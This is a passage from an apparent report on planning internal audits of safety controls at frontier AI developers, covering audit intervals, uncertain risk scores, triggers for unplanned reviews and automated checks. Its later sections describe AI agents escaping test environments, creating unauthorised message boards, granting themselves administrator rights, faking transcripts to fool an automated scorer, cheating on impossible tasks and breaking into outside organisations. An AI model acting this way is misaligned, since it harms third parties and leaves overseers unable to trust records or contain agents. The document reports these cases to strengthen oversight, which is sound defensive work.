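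All of this is about detecting problems. The average kitchen inspection took about an hour and an audit of isolation takes 80 auditor-days, so the percentages are a poor guide to audits at an AI company. But audits have deadlines too, and auditors who test the fastest-changing controls last, to keep the evidence fresh, will do their most important testing when they are tired and the report is nearly due. It would help to leave a few free days between the planned end of testing and the deadline, and to have someone who did not work on the previous audit rate how serious the new findings are.

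### The load on the audited teams

A plan that suits the auditors may still overburden the people they audit. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" when audits come too often.

Suppose each auditor-day also takes one day of the audited team's time. At the desired intervals, the evaluation team would lose 300 days a year to audits of capability evaluation and classifier testing. For ten people who each work 220 days a year, that is 14% of their time. Stretching the intervals by a factor of 1.40 reduces this to about 10%. If the board decides that no safety team should lose more than 5% of its time, this team's limit is 110 days a year, and hiring more auditors would not raise it.

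The desired intervals on the developer's list leave out the engineers' time, and counting it also reduces the shortage of auditors. If an engineer's day is worth as much as an auditor's, every best interval grows by a factor of √2, as it did for isolation. The yearly need then falls from 720 auditor-days to 509, which fits into the 525 available. The developer would still find fewer faults than it first hoped, but the longer intervals would no longer mean that it had too few auditors.

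The chief audit executive can reduce the load on audited teams without cutting the number of audits. One person in each team can handle all the auditors' requests, and the auditors can send those requests in one list instead of asking new questions every day. Gomez and colleagues point out that automated collection can supply logs and reports without repeated requests to staff.

### Narrower audits

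Auditors can check less in each audit instead of waiting longer between audits. This works best when most serious faults arise in one part of a process. Suppose half the work in an isolation audit goes into network connections and permissions, where 80% of serious faults arise, and the other half into slower-changing matters such as written procedures and the training of new staff.

At the stretched interval, a full 80-day audit would take place every 8.4 months. With the same number of auditor-days, the auditors could check connections and permissions every 6.3 months and everything else every 12.6 months by alternating full audits with 40-day ones. This would reduce the harm from undetected isolation faults by 10% without taking more of the engineers' time.

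If faults were spread evenly across the process, splitting the audit would have no benefit, and auditors might miss problems that involve both parts. A narrow audit can also become permanent, because each year it seems reasonable to skip the part where few faults have been found. Developers should therefore record a separate last-audited date for each part in the audit universe, and audit every part within the longest permitted interval.

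### Sharing evidence between audits

Audits can often share evidence. Organisation charts, board minutes and the safety framework are useful in every audit of the eight units. Access logs for the model weights also show which employees were using unreleased models, so the weight-access and internal-monitoring audits can share them. Gomez and colleagues expect some savings from shared evidence when auditors plan work on models, systems and governance together. If sharing saved a tenth of all auditor-days, the yearly need would fall from 720 to 648, and the stretch without any fixed dates would fall from 1.37 to 1.23.

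Shared evidence goes out of date at different speeds, so each item needs a date and a note of who tested it and how. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If the access logs leave out contractors, every audit that relies on them will miss contractors' access too, and agreement between the audits will look like confirmation. Auditors should retest a sample of shared evidence each time they use it.

Stored audit evidence is also a target for theft, because it describes how the company's controls work and would help an attacker get around them. It should be protected at least as well as the systems it describes.

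### Checking that earlier faults were repaired

An audit prevents harm only if the company fixes what the auditors find. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding, about logs deleted too early, in which the report names who is responsible for the fix and when it is due. They also want evidence before anyone closes a finding. This takes auditors' time, which a plan can easily leave out.

Checking that repairs have been made is worth the time. In the earlier scoring example, an audit of incident response avoided 146 units of harm in 80 days, assuming the company would repair 90% of what the auditors found. Suppose it would repair only 60% if nobody checked. Ten days of checking would then account for 49 of the 146 units, or almost five per day, whereas every audit scored in that example avoided fewer than two per day.

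The check should test the repair itself, because a closed ticket shows only that somebody marked the work as done. If the response team says it now keeps logs of flagged sessions for 90 days, the auditor can pick a session from 80 days ago and ask to see its log. If the team says it has rehearsed its response plan, the auditor can read the record of the rehearsal and attend the next one. Some repairs also need a second check after the next model release.

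The plan for the first year sets aside only 25 days for checking repairs, since the developer has few earlier audits to follow up. Once every audit leads to repairs, checking them might take a tenth as long as the audits. The yearly need would then be 792 auditor-days and the stretch 1.51, so an audit due every six months would take place about every nine. Skipping the checks would let the developer audit more often, but it would repair less of what it found.

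## Prioritising when risk scores are uncertain

The invented developer's audit plan depends on risk scores that could be badly wrong. The chief audit executive can't wait for better scores, because audits are among the main ways to get them. The plan therefore has to account for how uncertain each score is.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

One process might have a risk score of 9 because three people examined it and all gave it a 9. Another might have a 9 because the team that runs it gave it a 4, the auditors gave it a 14, and someone averaged the two. Anyone who sees only the final scores would treat the two processes alike.

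| Source of uncertainty | Example at the invented developer | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Nobody has rehearsed the incident-response plan | Exercises |
| Disagreement among scorers | Security engineers and evaluators have different attackers in mind | Comparing reasons, though some disagreement may remain |
| Unknown control strength | Nobody independent has tested the limits on weight access | A test of the control |
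| Information from the team being scored | The response engineers describe their own plan | Records that the auditors collect themselves |
| Harm without precedent | Use of stolen weights in a mass-casualty attack | Very little, though near misses help |

An audit can settle some of these questions. For example, testing the access controls would show whether the residual risk of weight access is closer to 4 or to 16. But no audit can settle how much a model would help a beginner build a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so well-informed scorers may keep disagreeing.

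Auditors should take particular care with information from the audited team, because the team can shape what they see. In *Accounting for failure*, a study of hospital regulation in England, an informant describes hospitals "rolling out the red carpet" for inspectors and sending unpresentable people on leave for the day. Unannounced visits helped counter this. A score based only on policies should also have a wide range, because policies don't show whether staff follow them.

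### Four ways to rank two processes

Suppose the security team has spent a year trying to copy a dummy file of model weights while the auditors watched. Weight access now has a risk score of 12 with a standard deviation of 1, so the true value is probably within about one point of 12. Nobody has tested the monitoring of internal model use, which has a score of 9 with a standard deviation of 5.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the scores has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1. Monitoring then has a 28% chance of being the riskier process.

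The auditors have time for one 80-day audit. Before committing to a full audit, they could spend a few days on a scoping review to find out how serious a process's problems are. Suppose each score is proportional to the harm that a full audit would prevent.

| Ranking rule | Weight access | Monitoring | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 12 | 9 | Weight access |
| Pessimistic bound (a 5% chance that the risk is higher) | 13.6 | 17.2 | Monitoring |
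| Chance of belonging to a top group that starts at 10 | 98% | 42% | Weight access |
| Chance of belonging to a top group that starts at 15 | 0.1% | 12% | Monitoring |
| Average gain from a scoping review | Less than 0.001 | 0.84 | Monitoring |

**Mean score.** Ranking by the mean prevents the most harm on average, provided the means are sound and nobody needs the findings for later plans. It misleads when the means are raw scores, because a process with a very uncertain score can reach the top of a list by luck. The usual correction pulls each score towards the average, and pulls uncertain scores furthest:

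corrected score = average + (raw score − average) × s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true scores across the list, and e is the standard deviation of the error in this score. Suppose the average is 8 and s is 3. A raw score of 15 with an e of 5 becomes 9.9, while a raw score of 12 with an e of 1 becomes 11.6, so the order reverses.

Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, found that the correction creates its own bias when the aim is to identify the true top group. Ranking by raw score selects too many units with large errors, while ranking by corrected mean selects too many with small errors. Their alternative ranks units by their chance of belonging to the top group, calculated for every possible group size. They designed it for long lists, such as thousands of genes. With only eight processes, the developer has too little data to estimate s reliably and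 has to choose it by judgement.

Ranking processes by their **chance of belonging to the top group** suits a board that has set a limit on risk and wants to find every process above it. The ranking depends on the group's cut-off. In the example, monitoring comes first whenever the cut-off is above 12.75. The rule also treats a process just over the cut-off like one far above it.

Even the best selection rule may not identify the top group well. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, studied how to pick the best tenth of a large group from noisy measurements. When the measurement errors were as large as the real differences, each pick could have little better than even odds of being in the top tenth, even if the person choosing knew exactly how quality varied across the group.

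Ranking by the pessimistic bound gives teams a reason to document their controls. If the monitoring team supplies good records and its standard deviation falls from 5 to 2, its bound drops from 17.2 to 12.3 and it moves behind weight access in the audit order, even though its mean score is still 9. Under a ranking by mean, a team with something to hide could gain by withholding records. But a team can also produce paperwork to avoid an audit, so auditors should narrow a range only for evidence they have checked.

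An upper bound on risk is misleading when people treat it as the best estimate. If an assessor gives each of three independent factors a value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the chance that all three exceed their values is 1 in 8,000.

A pessimistic value for one input can also make the final risk estimate too optimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. A pessimistic upper bound for the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while their best estimate of the rate put it at 5.3%. An auditor who assumes the highest plausible rate of false alarms could likewise dismiss a real alert about stolen model weights.

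A scoping review of monitoring would change the auditors' choice about 27% of the time, while one of weight access almost never would. The monitoring review's average gain of 0.84 is 7% of what an audit of weight access would achieve, so the review should take no more than 7% of 80 days, or five to six days. This limit assumes that the review reveals the exact risk. If it removed only half the uncertainty (measured as variance), it would be worth less than three days. If monitoring had scored 11 instead of 9, an exact review would be worth about ten days. A quick review can also mislead auditors by finding only the obvious faults.

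The normal distribution is a simplification. It gives monitoring a 4% chance of a risk below zero, and real estimates of harm usually have a long upper tail. A lognormal distribution has such a tail. With the same mean and standard deviation, it would lower the chance that monitoring's risk exceeds 12 from 27% to 21%, but raise the chance that it exceeds 20 from 1.4% to 3.6%.

The invented developer could sensibly rank processes by their corrected mean risk scores, then do short scoping reviews of those whose score ranges are wide enough to change the plan. It can reserve the pessimistic bound for irreversible harms, such as theft of the weights.

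### What tax audits show about learning

Auditors who always examine the processes where they expect the most serious faults learn little about the rest. To learn more, they will have to spend some of their time on processes that turn out to be fine. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces the same trade-off on a much larger scale. It audits some tax returns because they look suspicious, and a random sample of others almost line by line to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationally.

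Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used the random audits for 2006 to 2014, so they already knew what each audit had found. In each simulated year, a selection rule picked 600 returns from more than 10,000. A model trained on earlier results used 500 items of information about each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would yield. Results arrived after a delay, so the picks for the first two years were random. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times, using a different 80% of the data each time.

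They compared several ways of using the predictions:

- Greedy selection takes the returns with the highest predicted yield.
- A mixed rule does the same for most picks but chooses some at random.
- An uncertainty bonus raises the ranking of returns whose yield is hard to predict.
- Adaptive bin sampling groups returns by predicted yield and draws from the groups at random, favouring those with higher yields. In the national estimate, returns that had a small chance of selection then count for more, which removes the bias.

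| Selection rule | Extra tax found | Bias of the national estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Uncertainty bonus | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Mixed | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

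Using some audits to learn reduced the tax found by little, if at all. The four rules that used predictions found similar amounts, with overlapping margins of error. Choosing 10% of returns at random cut the bias by more than half.

Henderson and colleagues favour adaptive bin sampling because the IRS needs unbiased estimates, but the method's estimates varied widely between simulations. Combining bias and variation into one typical error (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives about 10% for the mixed rule, 19% for greedy selection and 31% for adaptive bin sampling. A developer that is not required to produce unbiased estimates would do better with the mixed rule.

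The uncertainty bonus shifted audits towards people with high incomes but did not increase the amount of tax found. The model's errors were largest for these people's returns, perhaps because there were few of them or because even thorough audits miss some of what wealthy people owe. Ranking processes by a pessimistic bound on their risk has the same weakness, since it also gives priority to processes whose risk would remain hard to predict after an audit.

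Greedy selection did well partly because it explored by accident. Taxpayers and their returns changed from year to year, and the model's errors made it select many returns that a random draw might have chosen. The invented developer would not get this accidental exploration, because it has the same eight processes every year.

The developer also does only about six full audits a year, so a 10% share for learning is less than one audit. It has to learn mainly from small checks, such as the ten-day checks it selects at random. Auditing one plumber's tax return provides some information about other plumbers' returns, but auditing the staff channel provides little about the isolation of agents. The developer should therefore direct some of its learning at processes with low scores and wide ranges, especially if the findings will stay valid for more than one planning round. Studying a test environment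 that engineers will replace next month is of little use.

The simulation treated the examiners' findings as the truth. According to GAO's *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report from the US Congress's audit office, the IRS estimates that examiners miss nearly half of what individuals under-report. Correcting for this raises its estimate of this under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The correction compares examiners with a hypothetical best examiner and generally needs at least 15 audits of the same type of income from each examiner, far more than the developer could supply. It also can't account for anything that every examiner misses.

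A developer can check the correction by auditing the same process twice, which IRS officials told GAO they can't do with the same taxpayer. Suppose two auditors examine isolation separately, and one finds six faults and the other five, with three in common. The second auditor found half of the faults the first had found, so the second auditor's five are probably about half of all the faults. That suggests ten in total, two of which neither auditor found. The true number is probably higher, because both auditors tend to find the easy faults.

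### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the auditors draw 20 flagged sessions at random and find that the response team has kept the logs of every one. If the team loses a share p of its logs, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

The team could therefore be losing about one log in seven. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends this formula for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed, and warns against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

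| Highest failure rate the auditors want to allow | Clean random samples needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

For samples above 30, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that anyone who reads "no events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the auditors would notice only 70% of missing logs, the upper limit rises from 14% to 20%. If the response team chose the 20 sessions, the formula doesn't apply.

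Whether 14% is acceptable depends on the control. It may be tolerable for late paperwork but not for the mechanism that shuts down a model. A developer that rehearses its response plan twice a year will need ten years to complete 20 rehearsals, and its staff and models will have changed by then. Auditors can instead test parts of the process more often. An automated test could trigger the shutdown mechanism 299 times, but it would not show whether the on-call engineer responds.

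Earlier evidence can justify more confidence than the sample alone. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The sample alone gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. If doctors start from the old agent's known rate of 0.15% and expect the new one to be similar, the limit falls to 0.11%. Because the starting assumption can change the result this much, auditors should write theirs down. They have no good reason to start from a low failure rate for a control that nobody has tested before.

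### Recording ranges and testing the plan

When scorers rate a process separately, each should write down a low, a central and a high value. If the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of falling above the high one, dividing the distance between them by 3.3 gives an approximate standard deviation. The record should include every scorer's values, the average, the date, the evidence and the main reason for the width of the range. Scorers could also note where the evidence is strong and where it is limited, as METR did when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, a review that Gomez and colleagues describe.

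The chief audit executive can then check whether different scores would change the plan. In the earlier scoring example, incident response came first, with 1.82 units of harm avoided per auditor-day, and isolation came second, with 1.18. Isolation would move ahead if its chance of an undetected fault were above 46% instead of the estimated 30%. A chance that high is quite possible, but the plan already covers both processes in the first half of the year, so the wrong order would delay the isolation audit by at most a few months.

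An audit of safety-classifier testing would rank above one of release decisions only if the company would fix at least 63% of what the auditors found, and the estimate was 10%. The chief audit executive can therefore leave it near the bottom of the ranking unless the engineers find a new way to strengthen the classifier.

Once every process has a range of possible risk scores, developers can use a spreadsheet to draw thousands of sets of scores from those ranges and count how often each process makes the audit plan. A process that appears in 95% of the plans can be included without further debate, while one that appears in about half is a good candidate for a scoping review. The draws should allow for shared errors, since one wrong assumption about attackers could raise or lower several scores together.

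Precision matters less for audit intervals, because an interval twice or half the best length adds only 25% to the total cost.

### Checking scores against findings

A risk score can combine many indicators and still fail to predict what inspectors will find. *Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) tested a scoring system that the regulator of English hospitals planned to use to choose its inspections. The system combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and reports from whistle-blowers, into one risk score for each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). The study compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections by large expert teams.

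| Risk group | Inspections | Rated "Requires improvement" or "Inadequate" |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| Low risk | 53 | 43 (81%) |

The risk groups matched the inspection results in 47.6% of cases, whereas predicting that every trust was performing poorly would have been right in 80%. The highest of the regulator's six risk bands contained only 6 of the 13 trusts that inspectors rated "Inadequate". The inspectors may also have made mistakes, but the scores were too inaccurate to be used for deciding which trusts to skip.

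Griffiths and colleagues could run this test because the regulator had committed to inspecting every trust, including those with low scores. They also used the original scores, although the regulator changed a trust's risk band after inspecting it. The developer should likewise store each score before the audit and never overwrite it. Otherwise the auditors may adjust a score to match their findings and later conclude that it was accurate.

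The IRS has far more audits to learn from than frontier AI developers do. Even so, *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by its inspector general, TIGTA, concluded that the IRS could feed audit results back into the models that select cases and do more to evaluate how well those models perform.

A handful of audits gives only a rough check of whether risk scores predict serious faults. Suppose 60% of a developer's high-scoring processes and 20% of its low-scoring ones have serious faults. If the developer audits five from each group, it will find more faulty processes in the high-scoring group 86% of the time. But if the scores are worthless and 40% of the processes in each group have serious faults, it will still find more in the high-scoring group 37% of the time.

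The chief audit executive can learn more from each audit by asking every scorer beforehand how likely the audit is to find a serious fault. If the forecasts for 20 audits are all 30%, about six of the audits should find one. At that rate, the chance that two or fewer would do so is less than 4%, so such a result would be good evidence that the forecasts were too high or that the auditors were missing faults. Collecting 20 results would take more than three years at six audits a year.

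## Changing the plan when risks change quickly

A risk score can be accurate when the board approves the audit plan and wrong two months later, because the company has trained a stronger model or given its agents new tools. The chief audit executive needs a routine for revising the plan and a list of events that call for revising it immediately. But constant revision is also harmful, because audits that are repeatedly postponed don't get done.

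### How often to revise the plan

The profession's Standards require a yearly risk assessment and a plan that keeps up with changes in the company's risks, systems and controls. In its planning guide, the IIA treats the yearly minimum as too slow for most companies today. It describes plans that the chief audit executive revises every quarter and "rolling" plans that can change at any time, and says some chief audit executives review theirs monthly. Gomez and colleagues write that many chief audit executives in fast-moving industries update their plans during the year. Neither source gives figures for how many do so.

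They consider a fixed yearly plan inadequate for frontier AI and think a yearly plan needs at least periodic updates. A rolling plan responds fastest, but it needs staff and tools to monitor the company's risks continuously, so they recommend it for well-resourced audit teams.

The table assumes that each revision takes the chief audit executive three days and that risks change at random moments.

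| Planning frequency | Average wait before the plan reflects a change | Days spent on revisions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 3 |
| Quarterly | 6 weeks | 12 |
| Monthly | 2 weeks | 36 |
| Rolling | Days | Depends on the monitoring |

Suppose serious faults in the isolation of agents rise from 0.5 to 2 a year. The best interval between audits then halves, from 6.2 months to 3.1. Keeping the old interval loses the equivalent of 154 auditor-days a year compared with switching, or about 13 a month. The average loss from waiting for the next plan is therefore equivalent to 77 auditor-days if plans are yearly, 19 if they are quarterly and 6 if they are monthly.

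Revising the plan quarterly instead of yearly prevents 58 days' worth of harm and takes nine more days of work. Revising it monthly instead of quarterly prevents another 13 days' worth but takes 24 more days of work, so it is worthwhile only if about two changes of this size happen every year. These savings are probably too high, because the interval formula counts every fault as a separate loss and the calculation assumes that auditors are free to do the extra audits. Quarterly revision still looks right for the invented developer, provided that urgent changes can be added to the plan sooner.

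### Events that force a new score

Certain events can trigger a change to the audit plan. The IIA's guide lists ordinary reasons to change a plan, such as new leadership, new systems, or warning signs found during another audit. For frontier developers, Gomez and colleagues add safety incidents, unexpected capability gains, and results that cross a threshold the company set in advance. A release without the required safety approvals would also justify an unplanned review.

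A trigger is useful only if someone has to report it and someone else has to act on it by a deadline. The invented developer might adopt the following rules, with illustrative deadlines in working days.

| Trigger | Signal | Who must report it | Deadline for a new score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capability threshold | A model crosses a threshold in the safety framework or far exceeds its forecast | Head of evaluation | 5 days, and before wider internal use | Rescore isolation, weight access and internal monitoring |
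| Incident or near miss | A control fails, with or without harm | On-call engineer, or anyone who sees it | 2 days | Pause the activity; start an unplanned review |
| Change in training or agent access | A new training method, tool, connection or credential | Engineer who approves the change | Before the change takes effect | Recheck the assumptions behind the last audit |
| Reorganisation | A process gets a new owner or loses a quarter of its staff | The new owner, or the personnel team | 20 days | Interview the new owner; move the audit if needed |
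| Control exception | Someone switches off or bypasses a control | Person who approved it | 2 days | Set an end date; review after a second exception in a quarter |
| Overdue fix | A serious finding is still open after its due date | Internal audit | 1 day | Raise the score; tell the board |

The first trigger has to apply to internal use as well as public release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues want a new risk report whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They point out that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An auditor who had waited for the announcement would have started at least six weeks late.

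People may hesitate to report a trigger that will pause their own work, so the developer can rely on them less by taking some signals directly from its systems. For example, the deployment log can send the auditors an alert when an engineer gives agents a new credential, and the personnel database can send one when a manager leaves. The staff channel is a second way to report triggers that these systems don't detect.

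Incidents at other developers should also be on the list. If another company's agents escape through a software component that the invented developer also uses, the auditors should check that component within days.

A new score doesn't always lead to a new audit. After a reorganisation, the auditors might interview the new owner, find that the same engineers still do the same work, and keep the audit date. They should record that they considered the reorganisation and why they left the plan unchanged.

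### Unplanned reviews

Gomez and colleagues allow six to eight weeks for an unplanned review, a period they took from the "rapid assurance reviews" of the Global Fund, which finances health programmes around the world.

Suppose an agent at the invented developer reaches an outside website. The on-call engineer pauses the test and saves the logs the same day. In the first week, the auditors settle on a narrow question, such as whether agents in any other test environment could get out by the same route. They spend the next three weeks testing connections and credentials, and the last two checking their findings and writing the report. They tell the engineers and the head of safety about anything dangerous on the day they find it.

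The review also adds work for a team already dealing with an incident. The auditors can start with the saved logs and leave the interviews until the engineers have contained the problem.

The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation into why an agent misbehaved could take weeks or months, and that narrower first investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. An unplanned review should therefore have a fixed end date. If questions remain, the chief audit executive can add a second review to the plan and rank it against the other audits.

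### Automated checks, and who checks them

In continuous auditing, a program repeatedly tests a control and sends the results to the auditors. At the invented developer, a script could open a test environment every hour, try to reach an outside address, and raise an alarm if it succeeded. This might catch a forgotten internet connection within an hour, whereas a fault that arises just after a half-yearly audit could remain for six months. Another script could compare agents' credentials with the approved list.

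The checks can fail too. Gomez and colleagues mention the worry that this leads to an "infinite regress", in which each tool needs another to oversee it. The risk of failure is greater when the checks monitor AI agents, because the agents may interfere with the records.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some of these agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and wanted to fool it. The investigators found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

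The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they used AI agents to read them. The agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR acknowledges that its investigators might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

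A person can end the regress by testing the tool by hand. The investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this, they concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board, although the transcripts held only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. An auditor can similarly pick 100 entries at random from a network log and check that the automated monitor recorded each one.

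Every month, someone who doesn't run the monitor could test it by opening a harmless connection that should trigger the alarm and timing how long the alarm takes. The logs should go to a system that the agents under test cannot reach, and any model that reads them should be different from the one under test.

Responsibility for the checks also has to be clear. If the engineers run them, internal audit can test them once or twice a year like any other control. If internal audit built them, an outside firm should test them, because internal audit would otherwise be judging its own work.

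### One change worked through the plan

In the earlier example of rising isolation faults, the invented developer's auditors finished their isolation audit in mid-June. It is now mid-October, the company has given the agents under test a stronger model, and engineers have found two serious faults since the audit. If the rate of serious faults has risen to two a year, the best interval between audits is 3.1 months, and the next audit has been overdue for about four weeks.

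The company should first ask whether it can undo the change. If the agents could work without the stronger model for now, withdrawing it would cost less than auditing twice as often.

If the model stays, the isolation audits alone would need about 320 auditor-days a year instead of 160, and the developer doesn't have the extra days. Under the earlier arrangement, with a yearly audit of release decisions and a 24-month limit for incident response and the staff channel, the other five processes share 425 auditor-days. Their combined need rises from 620 to 780 days, so their audit intervals have to be stretched by a factor of 1.84 instead of 1.46.

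| Process | Interval before (months) | Interval after (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of agents under test | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Capability evaluation | 8.8 | 11.0 |
| Classifier testing, weight access, monitoring of internal use | 17.5 | 22.0 |

Isolation gets more frequent audits, and the other four processes wait about a quarter longer. The board should see this table, because it may prefer to hire someone.

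Under the new interval, the next full audit of isolation is due around the end of November, but it is planned for the first quarter of the following year. The fourth quarter has 40 auditor-days in reserve. The random check takes ten, leaving enough for a six-week review of network connections and permissions, where most serious isolation faults arise. The auditors start this review at once and begin the full audit in January, without having to move any other audit this quarter.

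### Stopping the plan from churning

Risk scores fluctuate even when the risk stays the same. Suppose the developer gives priority to any process that scores 12 or more. If a process has a constant true score of 12, and each quarterly estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, the process will gain or lose priority every second quarter on average.

The remedy is to use separate thresholds for raising and lowering priority. If a process gains priority when its score reaches 12 but loses it only when the score falls below 9, the same random errors change its status about once every two years.

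Auditors also have a statistical reason to raise scores faster than they lower them. Two isolation faults in four months are about ten times as likely if the rate is 2 a year as if it is 0.5. To get equally strong evidence that the rate has dropped back to 0.5, the developer would need about 18 months without a fault. A single fault in four months is only 2.4 times as likely at the higher rate, which justifies a closer look but not a new audit interval. When the developer removes the cause, for example by withdrawing the stronger model, the auditors can lower the score as soon as they confirm the cause is gone.

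Developers should also freeze the near-term plan so that auditors can prepare and the audited teams can arrange their work. The invented developer could freeze the next six weeks and interrupt an audit in that period only if a control against severe harm failed. It would change later audits at the quarterly revision, unless a trigger required a change sooner.

Reserved capacity covers most surprises, but not all. After the random checks, each quarter's reserve has room for one unplanned review. If triggers lead to three reviews a year on average, at random times, about one quarter in six will need at least two. The chance of at least one such quarter in a year is 53%. Incidents also tend to cluster, because a company that finds one fault starts looking for others. The chief audit executive can borrow from the next quarter's reserve once, and after that has to postpone other work.

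The Standards require the board to approve significant changes to the plan, and the IIA's guide advises agreeing in advance on what counts as significant. For safety processes, the board should hear about every postponed audit, however small. The notice can be a single line with the old date, the new date, the reason, and the number of times the audit has been moved before. Without that number, directors may approve three reasonable delays without noticing that nobody has audited access to model weights for two years.

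The guide also suggests showing the board a list of the audits that were nearly included in the plan. If an audit cannot go ahead because the team being audited is dealing with an incident, the auditors can take the next one from that list.

### Would it have caught the July 2026 breach?

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach gives dates for the earlier signs. The agents were working in isolated test environments. They installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers so that the agents wouldn't need the internet.

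| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training runs, an agent tries to get out through Artifactory, and others start leaving each other notes there |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory; an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents give themselves administrator rights; a monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
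| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory; responders find the intrusion and block the known routes |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8–9 July | Agents find new ways onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and links it to the breach |

People at OpenAI saw at least three of these signs in time: the forbidden access in late May, the alarm on 27 June and the intrusion on 5 July. Under the rules above, the forbidden access was already a near miss and should have raised the score for isolation within two working days. The June alarm should also have raised the score for incident response, because the evaluation continued even though the responders had linked the activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. On 5 and 6 July, according to OpenAI,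 the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages.

Another reason for concern was that OpenAI had trained the main model involved for persistence and for working with other agents, which should count as a major change in training. METR adds that the test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs in the evaluation could not be broken into in the intended way. Persistent agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Auditors reviewing capability evaluation could have asked what agents do when a task has no solution.

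An audit on a fixed schedule would have begun between 26 May and 8 July only by chance. That period lasted 43 days, so a yearly audit with a random starting date had a 12% chance of beginning in it, and a quarterly audit had a 47% chance. An audit before May might still have helped, because the agents shared one set of Artifactory credentials by design, which an auditor could have questioned at any time. It would have been much less likely to find the flaws in Artifactory that the software's own developer didn't know about.

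A quarterly revision of the plan on 1 July would have come ten days before the breach. That would not have left enough time for an audit, but someone could have asked why the evaluation was still running.

Even a triggered review would barely have been fast enough. If it took six to eight weeks, its report would have arrived between 7 and 21 July had it started on 26 May, or in August had it started after the alarm on 27 June. Engineers could have received early findings sooner, but these might have led only to repairs like those of 5 and 6 July, when OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new workloads and blocked the known weak points. The agents found other weak points within days.

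Pausing therefore had the best chance of preventing the breach, and it doesn't depend on an audit report. The evaluation could have stopped on 27 June until someone outside the team approved a restart, and the restart on 7 July could have waited for an independent test of the repairs. Pausing these evaluations does delay a developer in learning which safeguards a model needs before release, and engineers will resent the pauses if most alarms are false. It would help to limit pauses for minor alarms to two days and allow longer ones only when an agent has got past a control.

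Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI writes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. METR did not check OpenAI's account of its response, and METR's investigation did not cover the training incidents in May, though several OpenAI researchers told its investigators that the models had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May.

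Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents dating back to April. A wrong setting is easier to catch than an unknown software flaw. If the settings had been wrong from the end of April to the end of July, a quarterly audit would have fallen in that period, and a yearly audit would have had about a one in four chance of doing so. Either audit could still have come after the first break-in. An automated test before each evaluation could have prevented that break-in if the test had tried to reach the internet from inside the evaluation environment rather than only reading the settings.

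## How other high-risk industries schedule audits

US regulators of nuclear plants, banks, company auditors and medicine factories have scheduled inspections for decades, always with too few inspectors. Official reviewers have investigated cases where those schedules failed. Regulators loosened the nuclear and banking schedules in 2026, so many published descriptions of them are out of date.

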